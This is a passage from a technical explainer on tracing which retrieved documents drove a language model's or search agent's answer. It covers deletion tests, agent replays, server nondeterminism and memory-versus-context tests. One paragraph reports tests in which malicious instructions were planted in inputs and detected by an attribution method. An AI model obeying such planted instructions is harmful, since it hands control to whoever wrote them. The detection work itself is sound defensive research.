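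Ten documents make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so the auditor should first narrow the list of documents with a score that takes less compute. Leave-one-out scores are a poor choice for this because they would rank redundant documents near the bottom.

### Faster methods since ContextCite

AttriBoT speeds up leave-one-out in several ways. It reuses the model's stored computation for the text before the removed source, which leaves the scores nearly unchanged. It can remove whole paragraphs first, then score sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. It can also run the test on a smaller model from the same family, either to produce the final scores or to discard unimportant sources before the large model scores the rest. Together, these shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times faster for models with about 70 billion parameters.

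On HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores. That sum would be too low for a paragraph that states the same fact twice. They also found a correlation of 0.94 between the scores of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so the smaller model's scores explained about 88 percent of the variation in the larger model's. Chlenski and colleagues found much weaker agreement on yes-or-no questions, at 56 percent for two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. A smaller model is therefore better suited to choosing which sources to test than to running the final test.

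TracLLM deals with both long inputs and redundancy. To find the $K$ most influential texts, it divides the input into at least $K$ groups, scores each group, keeps the best $K$, splits those in half and repeats until each group holds one text. Its scores can come from leave-one-out, from giving the model each text alone, or from the Shapley value, which averages a text's effect over all the subsets it could join:

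$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus s_i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup s_i) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $f(S)$ is the probability of the response with only the sources in $S$. Averaging over subsets includes cases where the other copies are missing, which is why *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares it with leave-one-out on a redundant example. But Wang, Zou and colleagues found that many subsets contain little information and dilute the average, so TracLLM keeps only the largest effects, such as the top 20 percent. It then takes the highest score that any of its methods gives a text. These choices make TracLLM less likely to miss an influential text, but its scores no longer estimate the effect of removing a text.

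AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, uses attention to make faster estimates. It learns from 2,000 training examples with 32 ablations each, which takes about 64,000 passes through the model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one pass, with accuracy comparable to methods that need many ablations per response. This training is worthwhile for an auditor with thousands of responses to check, but probably not for one with a single response.

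Redundancy affects attention too, since the model may divide its attention among several texts that say the same thing. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by scoring many random subsets of the texts, so that fewer copies share the attention at a time. It also counts only the tokens in each text that receive the most attention. In tests with malicious instructions planted in HotpotQA inputs, 95 percent of the texts AttnTrace picked were malicious, and it found 95 percent of those planted. TracLLM scored 80 percent on both measures. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per response, while TracLLM took more than 100. Planted instructions are fairly easy to find because they are meant to control the output, so these figures may not hold for a document that shifts a conclusion only slightly.

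In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026), Liaw, Mehta and colleagues introduced the first of these methods with a proven error limit. It estimates all the leave-one-out scores to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ using on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ evaluations, however long the input is. They also proved that no method of the same general kind can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The guarantee assumes that the model's output changes smoothly as each source fades out, and they have tested the method only on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Because the method estimates leave-one-out scores, it would still give documents A and B low scores.

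### What to remove and what to put in its place

An auditor can remove a document, a passage or a sentence. Removing a whole document takes the fewest tests and removes any repeats of the same information within it, but it doesn't show which fact mattered. Removing a sentence is more precise, but sentences often depend on each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. Single words are harder still, and ContextCite's predictions were less accurate when the sources were words. It usually makes sense to start with documents, then test passages and sentences within the documents that matter.

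The auditor also has to decide what the model sees in the gap:

| Replacement | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | No odd text in the input | Later text moves, and pronouns may refer to someone else |
| A placeholder, such as "[masked]" | The gap stays in the right place | The model may react to the visible gap |
| An irrelevant passage of equal length | Other text keeps its position | The new passage may distract the model |
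| Blocked attention to the source | The text stays in place but the model can't use it | The auditor needs access to the network |

The order of the documents can change the answer. In another RAGE demonstration, a model named Roger Federer as the best of three tennis players because the first document ranked players by matches won. When that document came second, the model named Novak Djokovic instead. Deleting a document moves every document after it, so the deletion could change the answer even if nothing in the deleted document mattered. Wang, Geng and colleagues point out that the response's probability can also change with the length of the input. If two kinds of replacement give the same result, that result is less likely to be a side effect of the edit.

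### Scoring the original words or generating a new answer

Scoring the original response takes one pass, involves no random sampling, and can detect small effects. But the score depends on the exact wording. In the sample log, the response was "The capital of Germany is Berlin (doc_4)." Removing doc_4 would make the label "(doc_4)" very unlikely, even if the probability of "Berlin" stayed the same. The auditor should therefore score only the words that state the claim.

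Scoring only part of a response can cause provenance collapse, because the earlier words stay in the input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." from a document that gives the birth year. The second sentence follows from the first, so the auditor has to score the first sentence or have the model regenerate the whole response to find the document.

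Generating new answers tests the conclusion directly, but someone has to decide when two answers mean the same thing. RAGE ignores capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces, but it would still treat "April 22, 2025" and "22 April 2025" as different answers. Sampling also takes many runs. If removing a source lowers the share of runs that reach the conclusion from 80 to 50 percent, 20 runs with the source and 20 without make that difference about twice its standard error. For a fall from 80 to 70 percent, reaching the same ratio takes about 150 runs of each kind.

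Many closed services don't return the probability of a given response, so generating new answers is the only option. Some do return probabilities for the few most likely next tokens. This is enough for yes-or-no questions, so Chlenski and colleagues could include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in their comparison.

### Rerunning the unedited input

Every removal test needs a control in which the model receives the original input again. The auditor subtracts the share of answers that change in the control from the share that change after the removal, as in the planting test. If the answer changes in 30 percent of runs without a document and 25 percent of reruns of the original input, removing the document accounts for about 5 percentage points. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol identical inputs twice, 3 percent of its answers to the control questions changed between right and wrong.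 Both sets of runs should use the same model version and settings, and preferably alternate, so that a change in the service affects both equally.

A second control is to remove an irrelevant source of about the same length. Yuan and colleagues used random masks that covered none of the annotated evidence, and these still changed 3.7 to 10.1 percent of correct answers, depending on the model. If removing a document changes the answer no more often than removing irrelevant text does, the test gives no evidence that the document's content mattered.

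## Replaying a multi-step run without one document

In a run with several searches, a document may matter mainly because it gives the agent a name to search for, and that search finds a second document that states the answer. Removing the first document from the final model call then changes little. To measure its effect, the auditor has to return to the retrieval event that supplied it, remove it there, and let the agent continue from that point, writing its own queries.

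*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, gives the general form of this test. If $U(\tau)$ is the outcome of a run $\tau$, the effect of an event $e_i$ in that run is

$$\Delta U(e_i) = U(\tau) - U(\tau[e_i \rightarrow \varnothing]),$$

where the last term is the outcome when the run continues from that point without the event. Researchers usually define $U$ as success at the task. An auditor should instead set it to 1 if the run reaches the original conclusion and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not the conclusion is correct.

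### The procedure

1. List the documents that the software showed the model after each search, using the log.
2. Choose a document to delete.
3. Restore the run to the moment when that search returned, with the same question, earlier queries, documents and reasoning. Software that can branch a log, such as ActiveGraph, makes this easier.
4. Delete the document and give the model the remaining results.
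5. Let the agent continue, with a working model and retriever, until it answers.
6. Compare the answer, the next query and the number of searches with those from replays that start at the same point and keep the document.

The list in step 1 has to come from the record of documents shown, not from the retriever's ranking. In the main experiment of this kind, *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026), the retriever returned 50 passages per query, and the software showed the agent up to ten that it had not shown before. A passage might rank second at the run's third step but be left out of the input because the agent had read it at the first. An auditor who deleted it at the third step would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the agent had never needed it.

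The auditor also has to decide whether to replace the removed document. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues left the agent with nine passages, but if the document had never existed, the retriever would probably have supplied the eleventh-ranked one. The auditor must also decide whether to block the document for the rest of the run. The replay tests the effect of the document itself only if it is blocked throughout; if a later search can return it, the replay tests the effect of that one retrieval.

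### The Bridge Evidence experiment

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an agent that searches Wikipedia, reasons about the results and searches again, up to four times. They sampled 1,000 HotpotQA questions whose evidence the retriever could find. For every passage the agent read, they deleted that passage, replayed the rest of the run and calculated three differences:

- **Answer:** the original answer's F1 score, which measures its overlap with the correct answer, minus the replay's.
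- **Next query:** how well the original next query retrieved the passages needed for the answer, minus how well the replay's next query did. The measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards ranking those passages near the top.
- **Effort:** the number of turns in the replay minus the number in the original run.

A positive value means that the passage helped. To combine the differences, they rescaled each one so that its lowest observed value became 0 and its highest became 1, then added the three. The answer and query differences ranged from −1 to 1, and the effort difference from −2 to 3. A passage whose deletion changed nothing therefore scores

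$$\frac{0-(-1)}{2} + \frac{0-(-1)}{2} + \frac{0-(-2)}{5} = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4.$$

They compared this score with a passage's usefulness to a one-shot reader, a model that saw only the question and that passage. A passage counted as useful if it improved the reader's answer over the one it gave with no passage. After dropping runs that ended in a single turn, they had 23,322 observations:

| | Score above 1.4 | Score of 1.4 or below |
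|---|---|---|
| Helped the one-shot reader | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Did not help the one-shot reader | 35.7% | 61.0% |

The rank correlation between the score and usefulness to the reader was −0.026, practically zero. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call the 35.7 percent "bridge" documents because they seemed to help the agent continue its search without helping a reader answer the question. When they replaced the reader with two relevance scores from the retrieval system, the share was 27.2 percent, but this excluded the 59 percent of observations where the two scores disagreed.

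These percentages are not separate evidence for bridge documents. As the paper explains, 96.7 percent of passages did not help the reader and 36.85 percent scored above 1.4, so two unrelated measures would put 35.6 percent of passages in both groups. The same calculation for the retrieval scores gives 27.1 percent. The reader was also very weak. Its F1 averaged 0.017 with a passage and 0.012 without one, so its scores could hardly distinguish useful passages from useless ones.

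The study also looked at how passages might affect the agent's next query. Names and other entities that were more common in relevant passages than in irrelevant ones appeared in the next query 6.1 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for entities found only in irrelevant passages, a ratio of 4.02. This comparison uses the original runs, so noise in the replays doesn't affect it. However, it doesn't show that the agent took the entities from the passages, because it includes entities named in the question, which are likely to appear in both relevant passages and the next query anyway. The entities that were more common in relevant passages appeared in the next query slightly less often when they came from bridge documents (5.1 percent) than when they came from passages that helped both the agent and the reader (6.2 percent), though the second group was small.

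### The sixth governor of Hawaii

One question in the study asks for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, who passed bills on global warming. The agent's first search returns a passage saying that Linda Lingle was the sixth governor, from 2002 to 2010. The passage doesn't mention her party, so a one-shot reader can't answer from it. According to Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, the agent then searches for Lingle by name and finds a passage that identifies her as a Republican. They say that without the first passage, the agent wouldn't have known whose party to look up.

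However, the paper later uses the same question to illustrate redundancy. In that account, the agent reads at step 1 that Lingle was Hawaii's first Republican governor since 1962, so a later passage about the party adds nothing. If both accounts describe the same run, the agent already had the name and the party after the first search and might have answered correctly without the passage about Lingle's term. The paper reports no replay result for this question, so the example illustrates how a bridge document could work but doesn't show that this passage was one.

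An auditor could settle this with three sets of replays from the first search, one without the passage about Lingle's term, one without the passage about the party, and one without both. If the next query still names Lingle when either passage is deleted alone, but not when both are deleted together, each passage was enough on its own. If it names Lingle even with both deleted, the name came from another passage or from the model's memory.

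### Reading the scores critically

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the model always picked the likeliest next token, and kept the hardware the same. They acknowledge that this doesn't make a model's output exactly repeatable, but they don't expect the remaining noise to matter across so many observations. They don't report any replays in which everything was kept, so it isn't known how often the scores would have changed without a deletion.

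Their argument works for averages, where upward and downward errors tend to cancel, but not for the number of passages above 1.4. A passage with no effect should score exactly 1.4, so even a tiny upward error puts it in the helpful group, while a downward error leaves it in the group that didn't help. Noise can therefore inflate the 35.7 percent. Random error also pulls correlations toward zero, so the near-zero correlation might partly reflect noisy scores.

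The averages suggest that many of the changes were not due to helpful content. The mean score was 1.391, slightly below the no-effect value, and deleting a passage raised the answer's F1 by 0.02 on average. These averages could arise because some passages helped the agent and others distracted it, or because deletions made answers better or worse arbitrarily.

The combined score also treats small differences in effort as influence. One extra turn adds 0.2, so a passage counts as helpful if deleting it leads to the same answer one turn later. If the deletion improves the answer's F1 by 0.3 but adds one turn, the passage still scores 1.45. That may be reasonable for someone designing a faster search system, but an auditor tracing a conclusion to its sources should report the three differences separately and judge influence on the conclusion by the answer alone. A different next query shows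 that the document influenced the search, even if the agent reached the same conclusion.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ is computed as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ is computed as 0.1. A server normally processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Everything it writes afterwards may then differ.

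Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports the results of asking a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs produced the same first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

Small differences can have larger effects in agent runs because each action affects what the agent reads next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of programming agents. In one pair of temperature-zero runs, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then phrased its next sentence differently. One run searched a single file and failed the task, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

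Other experiments give only a rough idea of how much this affected Bridge Evidence. In *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026), 2 of 188 requests produced a different function call when only the other requests in the batch changed. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) reports much higher rates with the same Qwen model that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used. Matteson cut math solutions at points where the model had nearly chosen another token and estimated whether the choice of token had helped or hurt the final answer. With continuations at temperature zero, two identical sets of requests disagreed on 13.8 percent of the estimates that could be compared. Feeding the logged text back in as a new prompt, which is how most replays work, raised disagreement to 40.2 percent. Matteson chose fragile points, so the rate for a typical document is probably lower.

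Engineers can now remove most of this noise if they control the server. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affects the order of addition, and all 1,000 responses about Feynman became identical. The change increased the run time in a speed test from 26 seconds to 42. Matteson's disagreements also fell to zero with this method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent. SGLang also uses a seed for each request, which makes sampling repeatable above temperature zero.

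Other methods differ in how much extra time and memory they need. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, nearly eliminated the variation by using 32-bit numbers, which took twice as much memory and time as the usual 16-bit format. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lets the server generate text normally. For requests that need to be repeatable, it then recomputes the text in a fixed way and redoes any part that differs. BlockLock keeps the shape of the calculation fixed for a protected request and was less than 1 percent slower than ordinary batching in one test.

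vLLM, a widely used program for running models, has a repeatable mode that is still in beta but has been tested with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (vLLM's *Batch Invariance*). Researchers could therefore repeat the Bridge Evidence experiment without most of the server noise. An auditor who uses a company's hosted model usually can't control how the server runs it, and has to measure the noise instead.

Even on a perfectly repeatable server, deleting an irrelevant passage may change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Replays therefore need the same two controls as a single model call: one set of replays with nothing deleted and another with an irrelevant passage deleted.

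### From repeated replays to an effect

Canale and Soulis (*ReplayRCA*, 2026) use the first of these controls to test whether correcting one action makes a failed run succeed. They replay the run five times with the new action and five times with the original one, then subtract the original action's success rate from the new one's. The replays with the original action show how often the agent would have recovered anyway.

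To test whether a document affected an agent's conclusion, an auditor can replay the run several times with the document and several times without it, starting both sets at the same point so that they have the same opportunity to diverge. Comparing the replays without the document to the single original run would be a mistake, because the agent may make different choices later in any replay. Shah (2026) warns in *Causal Agent Replay* that even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter for this reason.

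In an invented example, an auditor replays a run 20 times with a document and 20 times without it, using the original temperature. The agent reaches the conclusion in 17 of the replays with the document and 8 of those without it. The effect is $0.85 - 0.40 = 0.45$, with an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of

$$0.45 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{20} + \frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{20}} = 0.45 \pm 0.27.$$

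The document therefore raises the chance of the conclusion by between 18 and 72 percentage points. This formula is rough for small samples, and a better one, based on Wilson intervals, gives 15 to 66 points. Both intervals exclude zero, so random variation alone is an unlikely explanation. If the agent had reached the conclusion in 4 of 5 replays with the document and 2 of 5 without it, the rough interval would run from −15 to 95 points. Five replays were more useful to Canale and Soulis, who averaged over 62 failed runs, than they would be to an auditor who may have only one run to explain.

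The same approach works for the number of turns. Suppose the replays average 2.4 searches with the document and 2.6 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each set. The interval for the difference is about −0.3 to 0.7 searches, so there is no good evidence that the document affected how many searches the model ran.

Canale and Soulis kept only the 103 of 143 runs whose outcomes were stable when replayed. An auditor investigating a particular run can't discard it for being unstable. If only 9 of 20 replays with every document in place reach the original conclusion, the auditor should report that the conclusion depended partly on chance.

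### What a replay cannot restore

A log that stored the documents' text can restore what the agent had read before the deletion. After the deletion, though, the agent may write a new query whose results the log doesn't contain. The auditor then needs the document collection as it was on the day of the run, and on the live web, pages and rankings may have changed since then. Running the replays with and without the document on the same day stops those changes from looking like an effect of the document, but the result then describes the web at the time of the replays. More replays won't fix this because, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) notes, averaging reduces random noise but generally can't remove a systematic shift.

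A provider may also have withdrawn a hosted model, and a replay on its successor would not test the model that produced the original conclusion. Someone who has a model's weights can keep running the old version.

Tools can have hidden state that a log doesn't capture. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. Using the declared settings, they reproduced the outputs, database changes and test results of 42 runs. Most of the remaining differences were in the text about when a login expired, and did not affect the final database. But in one case, two replays matched on every output and database row that Liu and Lu checked, then wrote different data when given the same password-reset command, because their random-number generators were in different states. Resetting the generator before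 each interaction raised the number of reproduced runs to 68.

Before deleting the document, an auditor should replay the recorded actions and check that each tool returns what it returned originally, as Canale and Soulis did. Tools that send messages or spend money need simulated versions, or the replay will send the messages and spend the money again.

### The cost in model calls

Suppose an agent makes one model call to write each query and one to write the answer. With $T$ searches and $D$ documents per search, deleting every document once takes about

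$$D \times \big(T + (T-1) + \cdots + 1\big) = \frac{D\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

calls, because a replay from an early search has more of the run left to repeat. These estimates assume ten documents per search and replays as long as the original run:

| Test | 4 searches | 20 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 5 calls | 21 calls |
| Delete every document once | 100 | 2,100 |
| Delete every document 20 times, with 20 unedited replays per search | 2,200 | 46,200 |
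| Delete three documents from a middle search 20 times each, with 20 unedited replays | 240 | 880 |

The four-search column matches the limit in Bridge Evidence, but deep research agents often search 20 times or more. Testing every document properly is rarely practical in those runs, so the auditor needs a shortlist. Leave-one-out scores for the final answer would miss a document that only supplied a search term. Tracing the conclusion back turn by turn is more likely to find it, and the auditor can then limit the replays to the few retrieval events along that path.

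## Telling a source's influence from the model's memory

Deletion and replay are both unreliable when the model learned the fact in training. An auditor can remove every document that names Berlin and still get the answer "Berlin", whether or not the model originally took it from one of them. The auditor then has to test how the model answers with no documents, and how it answers when a document contradicts what it learned in training.

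### Why the original run can't settle it

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues argued that an auditor can't determine from the record of an ordinary run which source governed the answer. Let the record be $O = (q, c, y)$, where $q$ is the question, $c$ is the retrieved document and $y$ is the answer. Let $S$ be the source that governed the answer, either the document ($C$) or the model's parameters ($P$). Suppose two models produce every record with the same probability, but $S = C$ in one and $S = P$ in the other. Anything an auditor calculates from $O$ then has the same distribution for both models, so the auditor can't use it to tell them apart.

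For example, one model might copy the capital from the document while another ignores the document and recalls the capital from memory. If both receive a thousand accurate documents about capitals, their answers match every time. Collecting more records of this kind wouldn't show which model used the documents. Neither would a better measure of how closely the answer matches the document, or the probability of the answer, which is the same for both models.

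The argument covers only inputs on which the two models behave alike. They differ if a document names Bonn, because the first model then answers Bonn and the second still answers Berlin. To learn more, an auditor must therefore change the input or look inside the network. Yu and colleagues point out that such experiments show how the model behaves after the change. The results don't identify the source from the original record.

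### Asking without the document

The simplest way to tell a source's influence from the model's memory is to ask the question without the document, which researchers call a closed-book test. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, average accuracy was 0.73 with the document and 0.31 without it. Without the document, the model still gave 2030 as the date for global malaria targets. But when asked how many obstacles a document listed, it answered "many" instead of "two". An auditor can therefore say that the answer "two" needed the document, but not that "2030" did.

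A model that fails to recall a fact once may still know it, because recall depends on how the question is worded. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried three prompt formats and counted a fact as known if any of them produced it. That is a sensible rule for auditors too, since wrongly treating a fact as unknown would overstate the document's influence. Even several failures leave some doubt, because a document can contain a detail that helps the model recall something it could not recall from the question alone.

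The closed-book test should come before any test with an altered document. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models a false statement followed by a question about the same fact. The smaller models almost never gave the real author of a book. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the authors even without the false statement, so they had no memory to override, and their answers don't show that they favored the prompt.

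### Asking with an unrelated document

Replacing a source with an unrelated passage of the same length is a fairer comparison than simply deleting it, but the unrelated passage can also change the answer. If the model answers "Berlin" with no document but fails when given a passage about poetry, a test that replaces the source with such a passage could wrongly suggest that the model needed the source to answer.

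The size and direction of this disturbance are hard to predict. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens of plant biology between a false statement about a capital and the question. Pythia-2.8B then answered with the false capital 93 percent of the time, up from 29 percent with no filler. In other model families, the effect ranged from a rise of 23 percentage points to a fall of 39. A single passage may give an unrepresentative baseline, so an auditor should try several unrelated passages.

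### Altering the document

The most informative test keeps the document and changes the fact that matters. Researchers call the result a knowledge conflict, because the text and the model's memory now support different answers. Yu and colleagues ran this test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, together with controls that show which property of the text makes the difference. They kept only questions for which the model gave a particular answer, A, without any document. One passage supported A, and a minimally edited version supported an incompatible answer, B. The results for 113 questions were:

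| Text in the input | Answered A (memory) | Answered B (altered text) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage supporting A | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Passage supporting B | 31.0% | 63.7% | 5.3% |
| Unrelated passage of equal length | 88.5% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Passage supporting B, words shuffled | 60.2% | 31.9% | 8.0% |
| Passage supporting B, paraphrased | 34.5% | 64.6% | 0.9% |
| Evidence for both A and B | 64.6% | 7.1% | 28.3% |

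The first row is the Berlin case. Almost every answer agrees with both the model's memory and the passage, so we can't tell from the 99.1 percent which one the model used.

In the second row, the model adopted the altered answer on almost two thirds of the questions, even though its answer from memory was different for all of them, so the passage can control the answer. It kept A on 31 percent, but that doesn't show that it ignored the passage.

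The unrelated passages provide the baseline. With them, the share of answers from memory fell to 88.5 percent, and the model answered B on eight of the 113 questions. If those passages didn't mention B, the model sometimes picks B for reasons unrelated to the altered text, and the altered text accounts for about 57 of the 63.7 points.

Shuffling the words removes most of the passage's meaning but keeps the name of the altered answer. The model still gave B 31.9 percent of the time, so a little under half of the effect above the baseline seems to require only that the right words appear in the input. An auditor who sees the model switch to Bonn should run this control before concluding that the model understood and accepted the passage's claim. The paraphrased passage had as large an effect as the original edit, so a quirk of the edited wording is unlikely to be the cause.

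The last row matters most for real retrieval, where several documents often cover the same fact. When the input supported both answers, the model chose B only 7.1 percent of the time. An auditor who alters one document and leaves an accurate copy elsewhere in the input may see no change in the answer and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't follow its documents.

### When models follow an altered document

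The same Llama model followed the altered text on 94.2 percent of 779 questions from another dataset, ConflictQA. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* offers a likely explanation for such differences. When researchers in one earlier experiment swapped a name in an existing passage, models kept their trained answer about 47 percent of the time. In another experiment, researchers used fluent passages supporting the false answer, and models followed them about 96 percent of the time. A passage with a swapped name still contains details that fit the original answer, which may make the false name less believable. This is a good reason to update every detail that depends on the altered fact, as Xu and colleagues did with scientific papers.

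The paper divides conflicts into three situations. The model may see only a contradicting document, it may first have committed itself to its own answer, or the instructions may tell it which source to use. The experiment used 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and a one-sentence false document for each. In the second situation, the model's own earlier answer appeared as its previous turn in the conversation. These are the shares of answers that followed the false document:

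| Model | Document alone | After own answer, obscure facts | After own answer, well-known facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

The last column comes from 100 of the questions. When instructed to rely only on the document, all five models followed it every time.

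The results in the first column make the altered-document test less informative for large commercial models. In a variant where the prompt reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, the model followed the false sentence on 98.2 percent of the 279 questions it had answered correctly without a document. A test that is positive for nearly every fact, including facts the model knows, gives little evidence of where a particular answer came from. The conditions in the middle columns are closer to an agent's run, in which the model may write down an answer before it reads the document. If the auditor alters a document that arrived after the model wrote its answer, the model may keep that answer because it had already committed to it.

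Among the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters, larger models tended to give the memorized answer more often (rank correlation 0.53). The commercial models above are probably larger still, yet they almost always followed the document. Later training may explain part of the difference, because its effect on this behavior is large and varies between models. It lowered the rate of memorized answers by 13 points on average in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 21 points in one version of Ministral-3.

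Small changes in wording can matter more than any of this. Rephrasing the question alone changed how often a model gave a memorized answer by up to 95 percentage points. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) varied how firmly the text stated a false claim. Qwen2.5-7B followed the text 90 percent of the time when the text said the grass was "definitely purple", but 14 percent of the time when the text called this an unverified rumor. An auditor should therefore leave the original prompt unchanged and write the altered passage in the same tone as the original passage.

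These tests also put the model in an unusual situation. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that text from real searches rarely conflicts with the model's memory, and that artificial datasets exaggerate how often models resist the text. Most real answers therefore fall under the first row of the Llama table, where observation can't show whether an answer came from the text or from memory.

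### Using facts the model can't have learned

An auditor can avoid the model's memory by choosing facts too recent for it to contain. Fouilhé and colleagues mention Argentina's men's football team, world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training ended before that match can't have learned the result, although it might guess it. The auditor needs to know when training ended and should still run a closed-book test, because providers update their models.

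Testing with invented facts doesn't depend on a date. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each introduction, replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept each version consistent. For example, the injured and the dead still added up to the stated number of casualties. Each question required the same reasoning in every version.

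Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7 percent of the questions correctly with the real articles and 92.3 percent with the invented ones, so it can evidently answer most of them from the text alone. But its error rate was 1.8 times as high with the invented articles, and all nine models in the study scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on reasoning questions whose answers had changed.

Only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the wrong answers to those reasoning questions repeated the real-world fact, which doesn't fit the explanation that the models had been recalling answers. Familiar names seem to help a model reason about a text in some other way, which Tighidet and colleagues did not identify. Memory can therefore contribute to a conclusion without supplying it, and a test that looks only for the memorized answer will miss that contribution.

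To apply this method to a particular run, an auditor can replace the names and figures in the retrieved documents and work out what the conclusion should become. If the model reaches the new conclusion, the documents are enough to produce it. If it doesn't, the original conclusion may still have come from the documents, because unfamiliar names make the task harder. Replacing all the names and figures is best. For the three models that Tighidet and colleagues describe in most detail, accuracy fell until about half of the names and figures were invented, then partly recovered as more were replaced, probably because a half-changed article contradicts what the model knows about the names that remain.

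### Two ways a deletion test misleads

The first trap is preemption by memory, in which the model used the document in the original run but falls back on what it learned in training once the document is removed. An auditor can remove copies of a fact from the other documents, but not from the model's training. The trap is common, at least for well-documented subjects. With no document, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 62 percent of the 450 questions in *Three Regimes*, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 52 percent. For those questions, a deletion test would probably find no effect, whether or not the model had originally used the document.

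*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) describes a way to find out how a model that looks facts up in an outside database can still answer correctly after a fact is deleted from it. The researchers delete the fact, then ask about it with retrieval off and again with retrieval on. A correct answer with retrieval off suggests that the fact is still in the model's parameters. If the answer is correct only with retrieval on, the search helped to recover it, perhaps through an alias or a related entry. An auditor can run the same two tests on an ordinary retrieval system, but they show only what could replace the deleted source, not whether that replacement also produced the original answer.

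The deletion test can also err the other way, by overstating how much a document contributed to the content of an answer. The prompt in the sample log includes the instruction "Answer using the documents below." A model with that instruction may reply "I don't know" once the document is removed, and the test then shows a large effect. But in the original run, the model may have recalled "Berlin" from memory and needed the document only as permission to answer.

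Researchers don't seem to have measured how often an instruction makes a model withhold an answer it knows when the document is removed, but instructions clearly affect models strongly enough to cause this. In *Three Regimes*, changing only the instruction reduced how often models followed the same false document from 100 percent to between 6 and 71 percent. An auditor can check for the problem by running the model twice without the document, once with the original instruction and once with an instruction to answer from its own knowledge. If the model replies "I don't know" the first time and "Berlin" the second, the original instruction caused the refusal, and the deletion test is not evidence that the answer came from the document.

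### What an altered document leaves open

Suppose a model passes every test an auditor could want. It answers Berlin with the original document and Bonn with the altered one. It is tempting to conclude that the original document was the source of the original answer, but that doesn't follow. Here are four invented models, all of which know that the capital is Berlin:

| How the model works | Original document | No document | Unrelated document | Document naming Bonn |
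|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies from the document, and recalls only if there is nothing to copy | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin | Bonn |
| Recalls, and ignores the document | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |
| Recalls, but switches if the document disagrees | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin | Bonn |
| Copies, but switches back if memory disagrees | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |

The copying model in the first row gives the same answers as the third model, which recalled its original answer from memory. The second and fourth models also match each other, although one recalled the original answer and the other copied it. Yu and colleagues' argument applies again, now to the longer record that includes all four tests.

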